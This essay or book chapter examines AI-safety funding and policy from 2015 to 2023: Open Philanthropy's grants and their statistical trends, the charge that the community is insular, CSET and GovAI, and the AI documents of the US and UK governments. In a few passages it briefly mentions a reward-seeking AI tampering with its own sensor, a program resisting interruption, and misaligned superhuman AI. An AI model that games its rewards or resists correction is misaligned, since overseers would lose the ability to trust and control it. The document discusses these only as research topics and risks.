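By the time Farquhar wrote about a funding cliff, Open Philanthropy had decided to spend much more on the problem. Holden Karnofsky, its executive director, announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that AI risk would be a major priority for 2016. At first Open Philanthropy committed mainly senior staff time, because Karnofsky wasn't sure he would find many large projects worth funding.

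Open Philanthropy judged causes by their importance, neglectedness and tractability. Karnofsky's case for importance rested on *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He thought there was at least a 10% chance that it would arrive within 20 years. He thought people might misuse it, or it might pursue a badly specified goal with nobody able to stop it. He did not think a catastrophic accident was likely, because he expected people to take precautions, but he thought the stakes were high enough that even a small chance mattered.

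His main doubt had long been about tractability, or whether more work would help. He used to think that AI methods would change so much before transformative AI arrived that safety research done in 2016 would be useless by then. He changed his mind partly because transformative AI might arrive sooner than he had assumed, and partly because he had learned of problems that researchers could already study. For example, a capable enough program that learns to maximise a reward might tamper with the sensor that measures it.

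Low public attention could count in a cause's favour under the test of neglectedness. An extra million dollars usually achieves more in a field with very little money, because the best people and most obvious projects are still unfunded. On Farquhar's figures, another $1 million would have increased the field's spending by 57% in 2014 but by less than 10% in 2017. If progress were proportional to that percentage, the same gift would have done about six times as much good in 2014.

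Public attention matters to this calculation because it tends to attract other donors, governments and ambitious researchers. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, defines neglectedness as whether a cause gets adequate attention and resources, according to the reference site Longterm Wiki. Karnofsky did not think the headlines of 2014 and 2015 had brought useful attention or resources. Few organisations worked on the problem, their staff rarely overlapped with mainstream machine learning researchers, and Musk had turned his attention to OpenAI.

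If the public then lost interest, Open Philanthropy's case for giving became stronger. But its grants would have grown in much the same way if the public had never been interested, so they don't show whether concern moved from the public to elites and specialists or grew from a small group.

The neglectedness test can also mislead, because people may neglect a problem after looking into it and finding nothing there. An imaginary danger would get the highest possible score for neglectedness. Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* acknowledges that an almost unfunded area can be very promising but also very uncertain. The test helps only if the estimates of a cause's importance and tractability are sound, and for AI both estimates depended on contested judgements about the future.

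Karnofsky did not want to address the neglect through publicity because he thought that some of the press coverage had exaggerated the danger, and that more of it could lead to hasty regulation and turn AI researchers against the subject. Farquhar found that organisations did little work aimed at the public, largely because they were afraid of presenting the issue badly. The lack of public attention after 2015 was therefore partly a choice by people who were worried, so it does not show that they had stopped worrying.

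Karnofsky admitted that his thinking might come from an "echo chamber" of effective altruists and close advisers. To check, he and his colleagues asked to speak with 35 AI researchers outside their circle, making a special effort to reach sceptics, and 25 had agreed by the time he wrote. They met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected, but a few prominent researchers they suspected were very sceptical declined to talk, so the conversations probably made the field look less sceptical than it was.

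### Where the money went

Open Philanthropy made its first AI grant in August 2015, when it contributed to the research programme that Musk had started. These are some of the grants that followed:

| Year | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute | $1.2 million |
| 2016 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | $5.5 million |
| 2016 | MIRI | $0.5 million |
| 2017 | OpenAI | $30 million over three years |
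| 2017 | MIRI | $3.75 million over three years |
| 2018 | PhD fellowships | $1.2 million |
| 2019 | PhD fellowships | $2.3 million |
| 2019 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | $0.2 million over two years |
| 2020 | PhD fellowships | $2.3 million |
| 2021 | PhD fellowships | $1.0 million |

The Berkeley grant helped Stuart Russell launch his centre three years before *Human Compatible* came out. *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* reports that the grant was Open Philanthropy's largest for AI until then, and lists the Future of Life Institute and the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity, as other funders of the centre. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* records that the later supplement was for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers.

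Open Philanthropy was much less sure about MIRI. According to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017), it had made the $500,000 grant in 2016 despite strong reservations about MIRI's research, whose technical quality it found hard to judge. The next grant was $1.25 million a year, over 70% of MIRI's 2016 budget. Because the field had so few other donors, one with serious doubts about an organisation could become its main supporter.

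The OpenAI grant was worth $10 million a year, almost as much as Farquhar had forecast for the whole field in 2017. OpenAI, then a non-profit, was trying to build advanced AI as well as make it safe, and the grant was for general support. Much of the money may therefore have paid for work that Farquhar would not have counted.

Open Philanthropy (2017) described the grant as the start of a partnership. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. Daniel Dewey, who ran the AI programme, called the arrangement unusual because Open Philanthropy wasn't just paying for what OpenAI already planned to do (Dewey 2017, in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*). The grant makes sense as an attempt to influence a company that might one day build dangerous systems. It's strong evidence that the donors were worried, but a poor measure of how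 much safety research took place.

The grants in the table add up to about $48 million. The forecasts in *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, an analysis done as a paid trial for the research group Epoch, imply that Open Philanthropy's full total for 2015–2021 was about $215 million in 2020 dollars, an average of about $31 million a year. Other recipients included Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues in Montreal, who got what Dewey called a big grant, and CSET, the technology research centre at Georgetown.

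By 2025, Open Philanthropy had listed more than 320 grants, totaling over $450 million, under *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*. It had given out roughly half of that money before the end of 2021, when newspapers hardly mentioned superintelligence.

AI was still a minor cause for effective altruist donors as a group. *Historical EA funding data* records $2.6 billion in grants between 2012 and 2022, about 63% of them for global health. Open Philanthropy's AI grants up to 2021 were roughly a tenth of that sum. The surveys show a similar pattern, in which effective altruists became more interested in AI but most still put another problem first.

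### How a few large grants obscure the trend

*Open Philanthropy's AI grants* fitted a straight line to inflation-adjusted annual totals from 2015 to 2021. The line rises by $9.3 million a year, from about $3 million to about $59 million. The rise is not statistically significant. If giving had no underlying trend, chance would produce a slope at least this steep, upwards or downwards, about 11% of the time (p = 0.11), which is above the usual 5% threshold. The plausible range for the trend runs from a fall of about $3 million a year to a rise of about $22 million a year.

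The analysis treats this p-value as about 90% confidence that giving had increased, which is a common mistake. A p-value measures how surprising the data would be if there were no trend, not the probability that the trend is real.

Open Philanthropy gave far more after 2015 than in 2015. The weak test result doesn't cast doubt on that, because the totals come from its own list of grants, not from a sample. The result is weak because the yearly totals didn't rise regularly enough to suggest a steady trend. A typical year's total is about $26 million from the fitted line, nearly as much as Open Philanthropy gave in an average year.

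A few very large grants can cause this kind of scatter. In reply to a reader, the analyst tested the sizes of all 107 grants and found them nowhere near a bell curve. The average was about $2 million, so the OpenAI grant was roughly 15 times the average. An invented donor shows what one such grant does to a trend. Suppose the donor's small grants rise by exactly $2 million every year, and then the donor makes one extra grant of $30 million in 2017:

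| Millions of dollars | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | Fitted rise per year | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small grants only | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 2.0 | 0 (perfect line) |
| With $30 million recorded in 2017 | 4 | 6 | 38 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 0.9 | 0.70 |
| With the $30 million spread over three years | 4 | 6 | 18 | 20 | 22 | 14 | 16 | 2.0 | 0.13 |

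The small grants quadruple in every row, and the donor never becomes less generous. But recording all of the big grant in one year more than halves the fitted rise and makes it look like chance. If the donor records the money in the years the recipient gets it, the fitted rise returns to its full size, though the p-value is still above 0.05.

OpenAI received its $30 million grant over three years. Spreading the grant that way would increase the fitted rise in Open Philanthropy's giving from $9.3 million a year to a little over $10 million.

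Leaving out Georgetown's CSET would make the line flatter, because the centre opened in 2019 and every grant to it falls in the second half of the series. Each $10 million recorded in 2021 adds about $1.1 million a year to the fitted rise, compared with about $0.4 million for the same sum in 2019. Removing $40 million from the 2021 total, for example, would reduce the rise to about $5 million a year. A few decisions about one research centre can therefore greatly change the apparent growth of the whole programme.

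The labels in grant records can also mislead. In May 2017 Open Philanthropy gave the Future of Life Institute $100,000, mainly to run a call for technical research on AI risk, but filed the grant under "Global Catastrophic Risks", as Longterm Wiki shows. In 2022 a reader of *Historical EA funding data* calculated from the downloadable version of the database that Open Philanthropy had given only $1.8 million for AI so far that year. The compiler explained that the download kept only one label per grant, so an AI grant of over $13 million had appeared under "Longtermism".

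Accurate funding totals can still be a poor guide to a movement's future. In March 2021, a blogger argued that effective altruism had stopped growing after 2015, based on how much money it moved. GiveWell, which recommends charities, raised $595 million in 2021, twice as much as in 2020.

### What the money sustained

Dewey told effective altruists in 2017 that Open Philanthropy's strategy was to build academic and professional fields. He said nobody could test which actions today would make an AI transition go better decades later, but humanity would probably do better if transformative AI arrived after people had already spent whole careers thinking about it and criticising each other's work. A donor could also track the size and quality of a field.

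A new research field is hard to start because students need professors to supervise them, professors need interested students, and both need workshops where they can present their work. Dewey's team made grants to professors, held a workshop for them, and planned a fellowship for PhD students in machine learning, who already had most of the necessary skills.

Open Philanthropy's AI fellowship began in 2018. Its first four classes cost just under $7 million, according to the amounts Open Philanthropy lists, or about 3% of the funder's AI giving in 2015–2021. The 2022 class cost $1.84 million and supported 11 researchers for five years, or about $33,000 per researcher per year. Support this long can keep people working on a subject well after news coverage of it has faded.

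Dewey was less confident about the political side, such as how governments should behave if they were racing to build advanced AI. He said Open Philanthropy was not sure how to build that field or where to find people with the right mix of skills. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* reports that it went on to fund scholarships, advice about careers in AI policy, training for officials, and research groups such as CSET and GovAI. GovAI had run the 2018 poll that asked Americans about extinction, and Open Philanthropy also helped pay for AI Impacts' surveys of researchers, so some of the best evidence about how concerned other people were exists because of this donor's own concern.

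Career advice helped people turn an interest in AI risk into a job. 80,000 Hours, which interviewed Ord, Christian and Piper on its podcast, recommended work on AI safety and told people which skills and employers to look for. A student who had read *Superintelligence* in 2015 could find a next step without waiting for a university to offer a course. In June 2022 Open Philanthropy gave 80,000 Hours $3 million for marketing, which suggests that donors had become less hesitant about seeking recruits.

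These people argued about research and money on two online forums, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, while the more selective AI Alignment Forum carried technical work. A researcher could post a half-finished idea and get detailed criticism within days. Open Philanthropy also helped fund the forums, giving $4.5 million in September 2022 to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong. By then a newcomer could learn about the danger, train to work on it, publish and find a paid job with very little contact with anyone who doubted that it was real.

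### The charge of insularity

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy studied the AI safety world as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. According to Princeton CITP, they examined its forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. They argued that effective altruists, longtermists and people studying existential risk had merged into a single community, whose recruiting and research reinforced each other.

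Ahmed and her colleagues illustrated this with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom, follows the forums and takes a job building language models. The student notices only later how much the same community is shaping what companies, universities and officials think about AI. The account fits the idea that concern persisted in a niche audience and then entered elite institutions as members of that audience found work there.

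The study explains how such a community holds together better than it shows that this one was unusually closed. The team interpreted four activities that are central to AI safety, so they were bound to find the community's members talking to each other. Economists also have their own conferences, career ladders and habits of argument. Showing that AI safety was more insular would require comparing it with other young fields, for example by how often researchers in each field cite outsiders.

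Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that popular ideas may not be challenged enough because researchers and their funders often live in the same few cities, share offices and friends, and move between the same organisations. Transformer discloses that its own main funder is Coefficient Giving, which lends some support to the article's point about how few donors there are.

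Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a very long time in AI. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, said it was much easier to work with people he already knew. Transformer adds that peer review in computer science can be very poor, and that some overworked reviewers have ChatGPT do their reviews.

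These replies fit the field after ChatGPT better than the field of 2016–2021. When Karnofsky set out his priorities, he thought transformative AI could easily be more than a century away, so three months for a conference paper would not have been a great obstacle. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, gave a more convincing defence for the earlier period when he said that until quite recently most academics had dismissed alignment as "very fringe". People whom universities would not take seriously had good reason to set up their own institutions. But Krueger also found that safety researchers outside academia gave weaker reasons for avoiding the usual journals and conferences, including that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

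Open Philanthropy also made grants to Russell and Bengio, two of the most respected academics in AI, and tried to interview sceptics, which is evidence against the view that the group was closed to outsiders. However, Dewey said he preferred to fund academics through close personal relationships because his research interests were unusual and hard to explain. This may well have been the best way to find suitable projects, but it also favoured people who came to see the problem as he did.

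These findings reduce the weight of the agreement within the community, though a close-knit group can still be right about AI. If fifty organisations shared a few funders, read the same forums and hired each other's staff, their common belief in the danger was much weaker evidence than fifty separate judgements would have been.

### Other donors, and how many people the money represents

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, was the other long-standing donor. He co-founded both the Cambridge centre for existential risk and the Future of Life Institute, and in 2017 he funded a grants programme at the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*). The programme's first two grants, of $100,000 each, went to MIRI and the Future of Life Institute, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*.

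From 2019, Tallinn gave mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Longterm Wiki's *Longtermist Funders* puts his lifetime giving for AI safety at over $150 million and the fund's total grants at $141 million. These sums overlap, and both include the years after ChatGPT's release, when giving was much larger. The fund gave out $34 million in 2025 alone, so its total is a poor guide to how much Tallinn gave before 2022.

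The largest gift of the period came from Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum. In 2021 he gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency that Longterm Wiki values at $665.8 million, about three times what Open Philanthropy had given for AI in seven years. Because this was one man giving away part of a sudden fortune, the jump it causes in donation totals for 2021 does not show a similar jump in concern. The institute also works on other dangers and could take decades to spend the money.

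Something similar had happened on a smaller scale in 2017, when high cryptocurrency prices led several newly rich people to donate to MIRI. Gifts like these depend on asset prices as well as on how worried donors are about AI. The donors may have believed in the cause for years before they could afford to fund it.

In the first eight months of 2022, a fund backed by Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, made 76 AI grants worth about $20 million, by one reader's count on *Historical EA funding data*. FTX went bankrupt that November, a few weeks before ChatGPT came out, and the fund closed. The field lost one of its main sources of money even though AI researchers had not suddenly become less worried.

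Adding the sums together can also count the same money twice. Open Philanthropy gave money to the Future of Life Institute, which gave it to researchers, some of whom worked at institutes that Open Philanthropy also funded directly. Farquhar tried to remove such duplicates from his estimates but admitted that he might have missed some. Treating each gift as a separate sign of concern may also count the same donor two or three times.

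Unlike polls, grant totals give more weight to people who can afford to give more. If Moskovitz and Tuna had lost interest in 2017, funding for AI safety would probably have collapsed, even if thousands of researchers and officials had become more worried that year. Their continued funding shows that a few very wealthy people took the danger very seriously and paid others to work on it full time, but it doesn't show how many people agreed with them.

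The Long-Term Future Fund, which also began in 2017, pooled donations from ordinary effective altruists for work on the far future, including AI safety. It mostly made small grants, often to individuals. Because it also took large sums from Open Philanthropy, its total has the same problem as the others. The number of people who gave to it each year would be a much better guide to how widely the concern had spread.

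## Think tanks, government documents and the argument in policy circles

Donors who feared that AI could end humanity paid for much of the AI policy research that American and British officials read between 2016 and 2021, but little of that research addressed that risk. The largest of the new institutes, in Washington, wrote mainly about competition with China, skilled workers and computer chips. Researchers at Oxford continued to argue that AI could end humanity, but mostly addressed people who already took the argument seriously. The argument still reached governments. American officials described the danger in 2016 and advised against basing policy on it, and in 2021 the British government promised to take it seriously.

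### A $55 million centre at Georgetown

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University $55 million over five years to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which later tracked "Killer Robots" in the news. Georgetown called it the largest centre in the United States devoted to AI and policy. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had run IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services.

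Open Philanthropy explained its donation in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, drawing on *Technology Roulette*, a report by Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy. Danzig thought national security officials too readily assumed that better technology made a country safer. A country with the best weapons can still have accidents with them. It can also suffer from what he called emergent effects, which arise from interactions among the parts of a system and can't be found by studying one part alone. His example was the First World War. Open Philanthropy feared that advanced AI might lead to arms races, or tempt a government to strike first before it lost the ability to strike. It thought a single-minded pursuit of superiority could make both much more likely, and it wanted policymakers to hear this from advisers they trusted.

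This argument is about catastrophe, but it hardly involves a machine with goals of its own. "Accidents" could mean a superintelligence that escapes human control or a missile-defence system that misfires. Neither Open Philanthropy in its explanation nor Georgetown in its announcement of the centre used the words "extinction" or "superintelligence". Matheny told the university that AI would bring "profound benefits" and "new risks", and that officials wanted far more analysis of it than anyone was producing.

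Open Philanthropy also worried that the dangers of advanced AI were so speculative that useful advice might not yet be possible, and that drawing attention to the subject could lead governments to regulate too early. The centre also depended heavily on Matheny, and Open Philanthropy wrote that it would have to reconsider its support if he left. When he left for the White House in 2021, Dewey Murdick, formerly the centre's director of data science, took over, and Open Philanthropy gave the centre more money.

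Open Philanthropy gave CSET a further $8 million in January 2021 and $38.92 million in August. CSET, which gave the latest increase as $42 million, put its total funding at more than $100 million for 2019 to 2025. By Open Philanthropy's figures, its three grants to CSET come to about $102 million, close to half of the roughly $215 million it gave for AI between 2015 and 2021. Its other AI grants averaged about $16 million a year. Grant totals are a worse guide to concern about losing control of AI than they first appear, because so much of the money went to a centre with a much broader purpose.

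### What CSET worked on

By late 2021, CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had produced over 120 reports, which nobody seems to have counted by subject. For its first two years, the centre planned to study national competitiveness, the movement of talent and knowledge between countries, and AI's relationship with other technologies. Its researchers later wrote about the AI workforce, how immigration law affected it, and the transfer of technology abroad. They also published some work on safety, including a 2021 introduction to the field by Tim Rudner and Helen Toner, which explained why machine learning systems can fail in unexpected ways. But someone who knew only the centre's plans and announcements would have thought its purpose was to help the United States understand its rivals.

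The founding team makes this less surprising. William Hannas had been the CIA's main analyst of Chinese science and technology at its open-source centre. Michael Sulmeyer had worked on cyber policy at the Pentagon, and James Baker had spent 15 years as a judge on the military's appeals court. Open Philanthropy described seven people besides Matheny, of whom only Toner had a background in the small AI risk community. She had worked at Open Philanthropy and then studied Chinese AI in Beijing as an affiliate of GovAI, the Oxford group behind the 2018 poll of Americans.

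A sympathetic reader could see this as patience. Officials had questions about chips and visas at the time, and a centre that answered them well would have their trust if a more dangerous kind of AI appeared later. Open Philanthropy wrote that it wanted policymakers to have good advice "over the long run". This defence is reasonable but hard to test, because a centre building trust so that it could give a warning later would publish much the same reports as one that had lost interest in warning anyone.

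The choice of subjects could even have worked against the donor's aims. Open Philanthropy had warned about the pursuit of technological superiority, but a report that measures China's progress in AI gives officials a reason to seek such superiority. Officials can use the measurements and ignore any warning in the report that racing is dangerous.

### Oxford and Cambridge

GovAI, directed by Allan Dafoe, grew out of Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. In 80,000 Hours' *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, Dafoe described a group of almost a dozen people. Its funders included Open Philanthropy, the Leverhulme Trust and the Future of Life Institute (Dafoe, 2018, *GovAI Annual Report 2018*). GovAI shared a main donor with CSET, but its writing was much more direct.

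Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018) set out a research programme for a field that barely existed. He distinguished AI safety, which concerns how to build the technology, from AI governance, which concerns the institutions and circumstances in which people build and use it. A laboratory might know how to make a system safe and still skip the work because a competitor was about to overtake it. Governance research was meant to find ways to give the people in charge the time and incentives to be careful.

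Dafoe asked readers to imagine that, a year later, a leading laboratory realises a big push would probably give it superhuman abilities within 6 to 24 months, perhaps in hacking, persuasion, military strategy or AI research. Nobody would know which abilities would come first or how they would combine. Dafoe wanted researchers to work out beforehand what they would tell the laboratory and the governments that found out.

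He named four ways in which advanced AI could lead to catastrophe:

| Source of risk | How it could happen |
|---|---|
| Lasting totalitarianism | Surveillance, lie detection and autonomous weapons let leaders rule without the public's cooperation |
| War between great powers | A government attacks before a rival's AI makes it too weak, or a crisis escalates faster than people can manage |
| Misaligned superhuman AI | Systems that don't share human values cause extinction or another permanent loss |
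| Erosion of values | Competition repeatedly forces people to give up what they care about in order to keep up |

Only the third is the argument that Bostrom and Russell had made. The others require powerful AI but not a machine that resists its owners, so an official who found the idea of rebellious machines absurd could still take them seriously. Dafoe also connected them, because a race between countries would leave less time for safety work and make a misaligned system more likely. This connection is the best reason to think that CSET's work on competition was related to existential risk.

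Dafoe said he concentrated on extreme risks because he was writing for scholars, policymakers and philanthropists, many of them effective altruists, who already gave those risks priority. He added that he was not necessarily claiming that such outcomes were likely. The people he thanked included Bostrom, Ord, Karnofsky, Tallinn, Yudkowsky, Danzig, Toner and Luke Muehlhauser, who investigated the CSET grant for Open Philanthropy. The two institutes therefore belonged to overlapping circles, and their writing probably differed more because of their audiences than because of any disagreement about AI.

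The same researchers also wrote for outsiders. In February 2018 members of the Future of Humanity Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk joined OpenAI and several other organisations in publishing a report on the malicious use of AI. It covered hacking, drone attacks and political manipulation, and considered only technology that existed or was plausible within five years, which excluded superintelligence. The report gave the two institutes something practical to discuss with police and security officials, but it did not discuss the threat to human survival that the institutes were founded to study.

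### The White House report of October 2016

Governments had heard the argument before any of this work came out. In 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) held four workshops on AI, including one on safety and control, and invited public comments. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reproduces some of the replies, which show how organisations described the danger when they wanted a government to take it seriously.

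In the passage that MIRI chose, Bostrom's institute proposed four "shovel ready" research topics, such as preventing a program from resisting interruption and stopping it from earning rewards through unintended shortcuts. The passage didn't mention human extinction. OpenAI's Ian Goodfellow asked for public funding to study how machines could learn what people want. The most alarming lines came from Manuel Beltran, a Boeing employee, who wrote that artificial general intelligence had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences".

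Other organisations told the government not to worry. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, wrote that doomsday scenarios belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs". The US Chamber of Commerce claimed that people feared rogue AI because they thought machines could become sentient, but Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on consciousness.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the main American society of AI researchers, told officials that most of its field was sceptical of Bostrom's superintelligence, but it called safety research urgent and wanted a new discipline of "AI Safety Engineering". It considered losing control of an AI system no different from losing control of any other autonomous machine. An official could accept the whole submission and fund safety research without ever considering whether a machine might resist attempts to regain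 control.

The White House OSTP published the government's conclusions in October in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The report gave a fair explanation of the idea of an intelligence explosion and said that, in the worst case, computers might come to control many critical systems and leave people "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". It noted that the idea was an old one in science fiction and that some influential industry leaders had recently drawn attention to it, but advised that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy".

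Their reason was that the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near and medium term whether or not the fears were justified. It should deal with the security, privacy and safety problems of existing systems, and pay for some research on longer-term ones. They didn't claim that the fears were mistaken. If their reasoning is right, officials don't need to settle a difficult dispute about the future.

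The reasoning works for policies that are useful whether or not superintelligence ever arrives, such as developing better methods for testing software, but not for policies that make sense only if the danger is real, such as limiting how capable a system companies may build. The officials could leave the second kind aside because they thought general AI was at least decades away, and they cited a survey in which half of the researchers gave it at least an even chance of arriving by 2040. Yet they also recorded that expert estimates ranged from 2030 to centuries away. Someone who took the earliest estimates seriously would have had much less reason to wait.

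President Obama reasoned similarly in an interview with *Wired*, quoted by MIRI. He said he had told his national security team to worry more about nearer dangers, but he thought it prudent to look for benchmarks that would show general intelligence approaching. If people could see it coming over three or five decades, he said, "our kids, or our grandkids" could work out what to do.

This plan depends on a clear warning well in advance. OSTP had asked researchers what signs to look for, and one answer was a single method that could do work previously requiring several. Large language models nearly fit that description within six years, which left future generations less time than Obama had expected.

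MIRI called the report "very promising" and was pleased that officials had acknowledged the debate, recommended research on long-term capabilities and cited one of MIRI's own papers. Its satisfaction suggests that it had expected little. Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, was less pleased. The report had mentioned that many people compared AI's promise to advances in mobile computing, and Hibbard suspected that officials knew this was far too modest and wanted to avoid alarming the public. This was a guess about their motives, and the report's use of the word "extinct" counts against it.

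### The American commission of 2021

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018 to address the country's defence and security needs. Matheny was one of its 15 members. If CSET's founders had been making the argument about existential risk in Washington, the commission's final report of March 2021 would have been a natural place for it.

The main message of NSCAI's report was that the United States was falling behind. "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era," according to its *Chair and Vice Chair Letter*. The commissioners quoted Henry Kissinger's remark that leaders have the most freedom to act when they know the least, and that by the time they understand a problem they have often lost the chance to solve it. They used this reasoning to argue for moving faster, while people worried about superintelligence use nearly the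 same reasoning to argue for early work on alignment.

None of the 16 chapters in NSCAI's *The Final Report* is about general AI or losing control of it. The closest are one on autonomous weapons, which recommends steps to reduce strategic risks, and one on testing AI systems until officials can justifiably rely on them. Eight chapters are under the heading "Defending America in the AI Era" and eight under "Winning the Technology Competition". Two are about finding skilled people and one is about chips, where the commissioners wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of potential adversaries.

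NSCAI's *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, an introductory chapter, includes general AI in a list of research frontiers, alongside running AI on small devices. In a draft from early 2021, the commissioners wrote that breakthroughs were decades away and might never come, but would have an enormous effect on the economy, society and security. They concluded that the United States should not shy away from working towards them. They treated more human-like AI as a goal and did not suggest in that passage that achieving it might be a mistake.

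The commission used CSET's research, and the introductory chapter cites one of the centre's reports to support a statement about how much companies were investing in AI. This is real influence, but it is not evidence that the centre had made the commissioners worry about machines escaping human control.

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) its top recommendation, as The Obsolete Newsletter reported. A search of policy documents for "AGI" would rightly count this as growing interest in the subject, but it would be a mistake to count it as growing concern.

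### Britain's strategy of September 2021

The UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) is the best evidence that the argument had entered official thinking before ChatGPT. Most of the strategy is about making Britain an "AI superpower" through investment, visas and training. Near the end, under the heading "AI risk, safety, and long-term development", the government said it took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" and the unforeseeable changes such AI would bring to Britain and the world.

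"Non-aligned" is a specialist term used by Bostrom, Russell and the alignment forums, and an official thinking only of biased software would have had no reason to use it. Earlier in the document, the government wrote that general AI might sound like science fiction, but that concern about AI safety was "by no means restricted to the fringes of the field". A note to this passage links to a 2016 article in *MIT Technology Review* on why AI researchers do worry about existential risk, which Dafoe and Russell wrote in reply to Oren Etzioni. The argument can therefore be traced from two academics, through a magazine, to a document that ministers presented to Parliament.

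The government wrote that its first focus was on existing systems, and that it expected AI to disrupt society long before any system "wakes up". That phrase suggests that somebody in the department still connected the danger with machine consciousness. Under the strategy, the Office for AI would coordinate work across government to assess long-term risks, and officials would consult defence, security and research experts about how to "anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks". These were the last two of ten actions on governing AI. The passage gives no budget or deadline for either, and the strategy's summary lists the work on catastrophic risks among the tasks for the next 12 months and beyond.

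The three governmental documents differ in an unexpected way:

| Document | Advanced AI as a danger | What officials should do about it |
|---|---|---|
| White House report, 2016 | Mentions human extinction | Mostly leave it aside, but fund some long-term research |
| US commission, 2021 | No chapter on losing control | Compete, and make AI reliable enough to use |
| British strategy, 2021 | Mentions non-aligned AI and catastrophe, but not extinction | Assess the risk and learn how to prevent disaster |

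The American officials who mentioned extinction gave it little weight, while some British officials gave it more but avoided the word. Three documents from two countries are too few to establish a general trend, but the difference between 2016 and 2021 is evidence that concern had not died out among officials, at least in Britain.

### Where the people went

By the time of its 2021 grant, CSET reported that former staff were working at the National Security Council, at the White House science office and in Congress. Several of its founders later held senior posts. Matheny became head of RAND, a large policy research organisation, in 2022. Ben Buchanan, a faculty fellow at CSET, was the White House's special adviser on AI when President Biden signed an executive order on the subject in October 2023. Sulmeyer returned to the Pentagon in 2024 to run cyber policy.

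Toner joined OpenAI's board in 2021 and was one of the directors who removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Altman returned within days, and she left the board. Removing Altman was the most dramatic act by anyone from this network, but it took place inside a company and did not change any law.

The Oxford group also dispersed. GovAI became independent of the university in 2021, Dafoe moved to Google DeepMind, and the Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024. Jade Leung and Geoffrey Irving, both of whom Dafoe had thanked in his 2018 agenda, took senior posts at the AI Safety Institute, which the British government set up in November 2023. They worked there on testing advanced systems for dangerous abilities, so their careers do link the original concern to government work on it.

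The American careers are harder to interpret because the people involved would probably have held important posts without CSET. Matheny had run an intelligence research agency before Open Philanthropy paid for CSET and, according to Georgetown University, had co-chaired the task force that wrote the government's AI research plan in 2016. Most of his colleagues also came from government. The grant may have kept them working on AI and helped younger staff enter the field, but their later jobs don't show that a donor placed them.

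### Donors, ChatGPT and the surge of 2023

Politicians began to discuss superintelligence openly in 2023. Carnegie Endowment (2023) reported that Biden had described an Oval Office meeting about whether AI could "overtake human thinking and planning". The subject had also come up in congressional hearings and at the UN Security Council. Britain was preparing an international summit on AI safety, and Carnegie contrasted that theme with democracy, privacy, human rights and the effects on workers. Carnegie considered claims that superintelligence was near to be speculative, and urged leaders to remember this before taking steps as large as creating a new international agency.

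That October, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was helping fund AI policy staff in Congress and federal agencies through fellowships run by the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics feared that the fellows would draw lawmakers' attention to remote catastrophes and encourage licensing rules that suited the leading AI companies. The criticism deserves consideration because a lawmaker with few technical staff may rely heavily on a free expert, and the public can't easily see who is paying.

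CSET already had an answer to a similar suspicion about its own work. Murdick said in 2021 that the centre's funding let researchers pursue the most important topics, with no short-term projects to deliver, and that experts shaped the agenda. This kind of grant makes it harder for a donor to dictate conclusions, but a donor doesn't need to dictate them if it funds people who already share its views. Open Philanthropy had noted with approval that Matheny was unusually attentive to the risks of new technology and broadly shared its interest in doing good cost-effectively.

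The complaint about licensing fits poorly with Open Philanthropy's position in 2019, when it worried that heavy regulation might be premature and harmful. It could have changed its mind by 2023, when AI was far more capable. Boeing, Google's research company X and the Chamber of Commerce also tried to persuade officials, sending the White House their views in 2016. A fair account of influence would have to measure theirs too.

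The other explanation for the 2023 surge is that ChatGPT would have caused it regardless of who had been funding think tanks. These donors had been giving money for years without anything comparable happening, and the surge came within months of the chatbot's release. Well-known scientists who did not need the donors' support, such as Geoffrey Hinton, also said publicly that they were frightened. Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, found that Britain changed its approach to governing AI in response to a perceived crisis after the new models came out.

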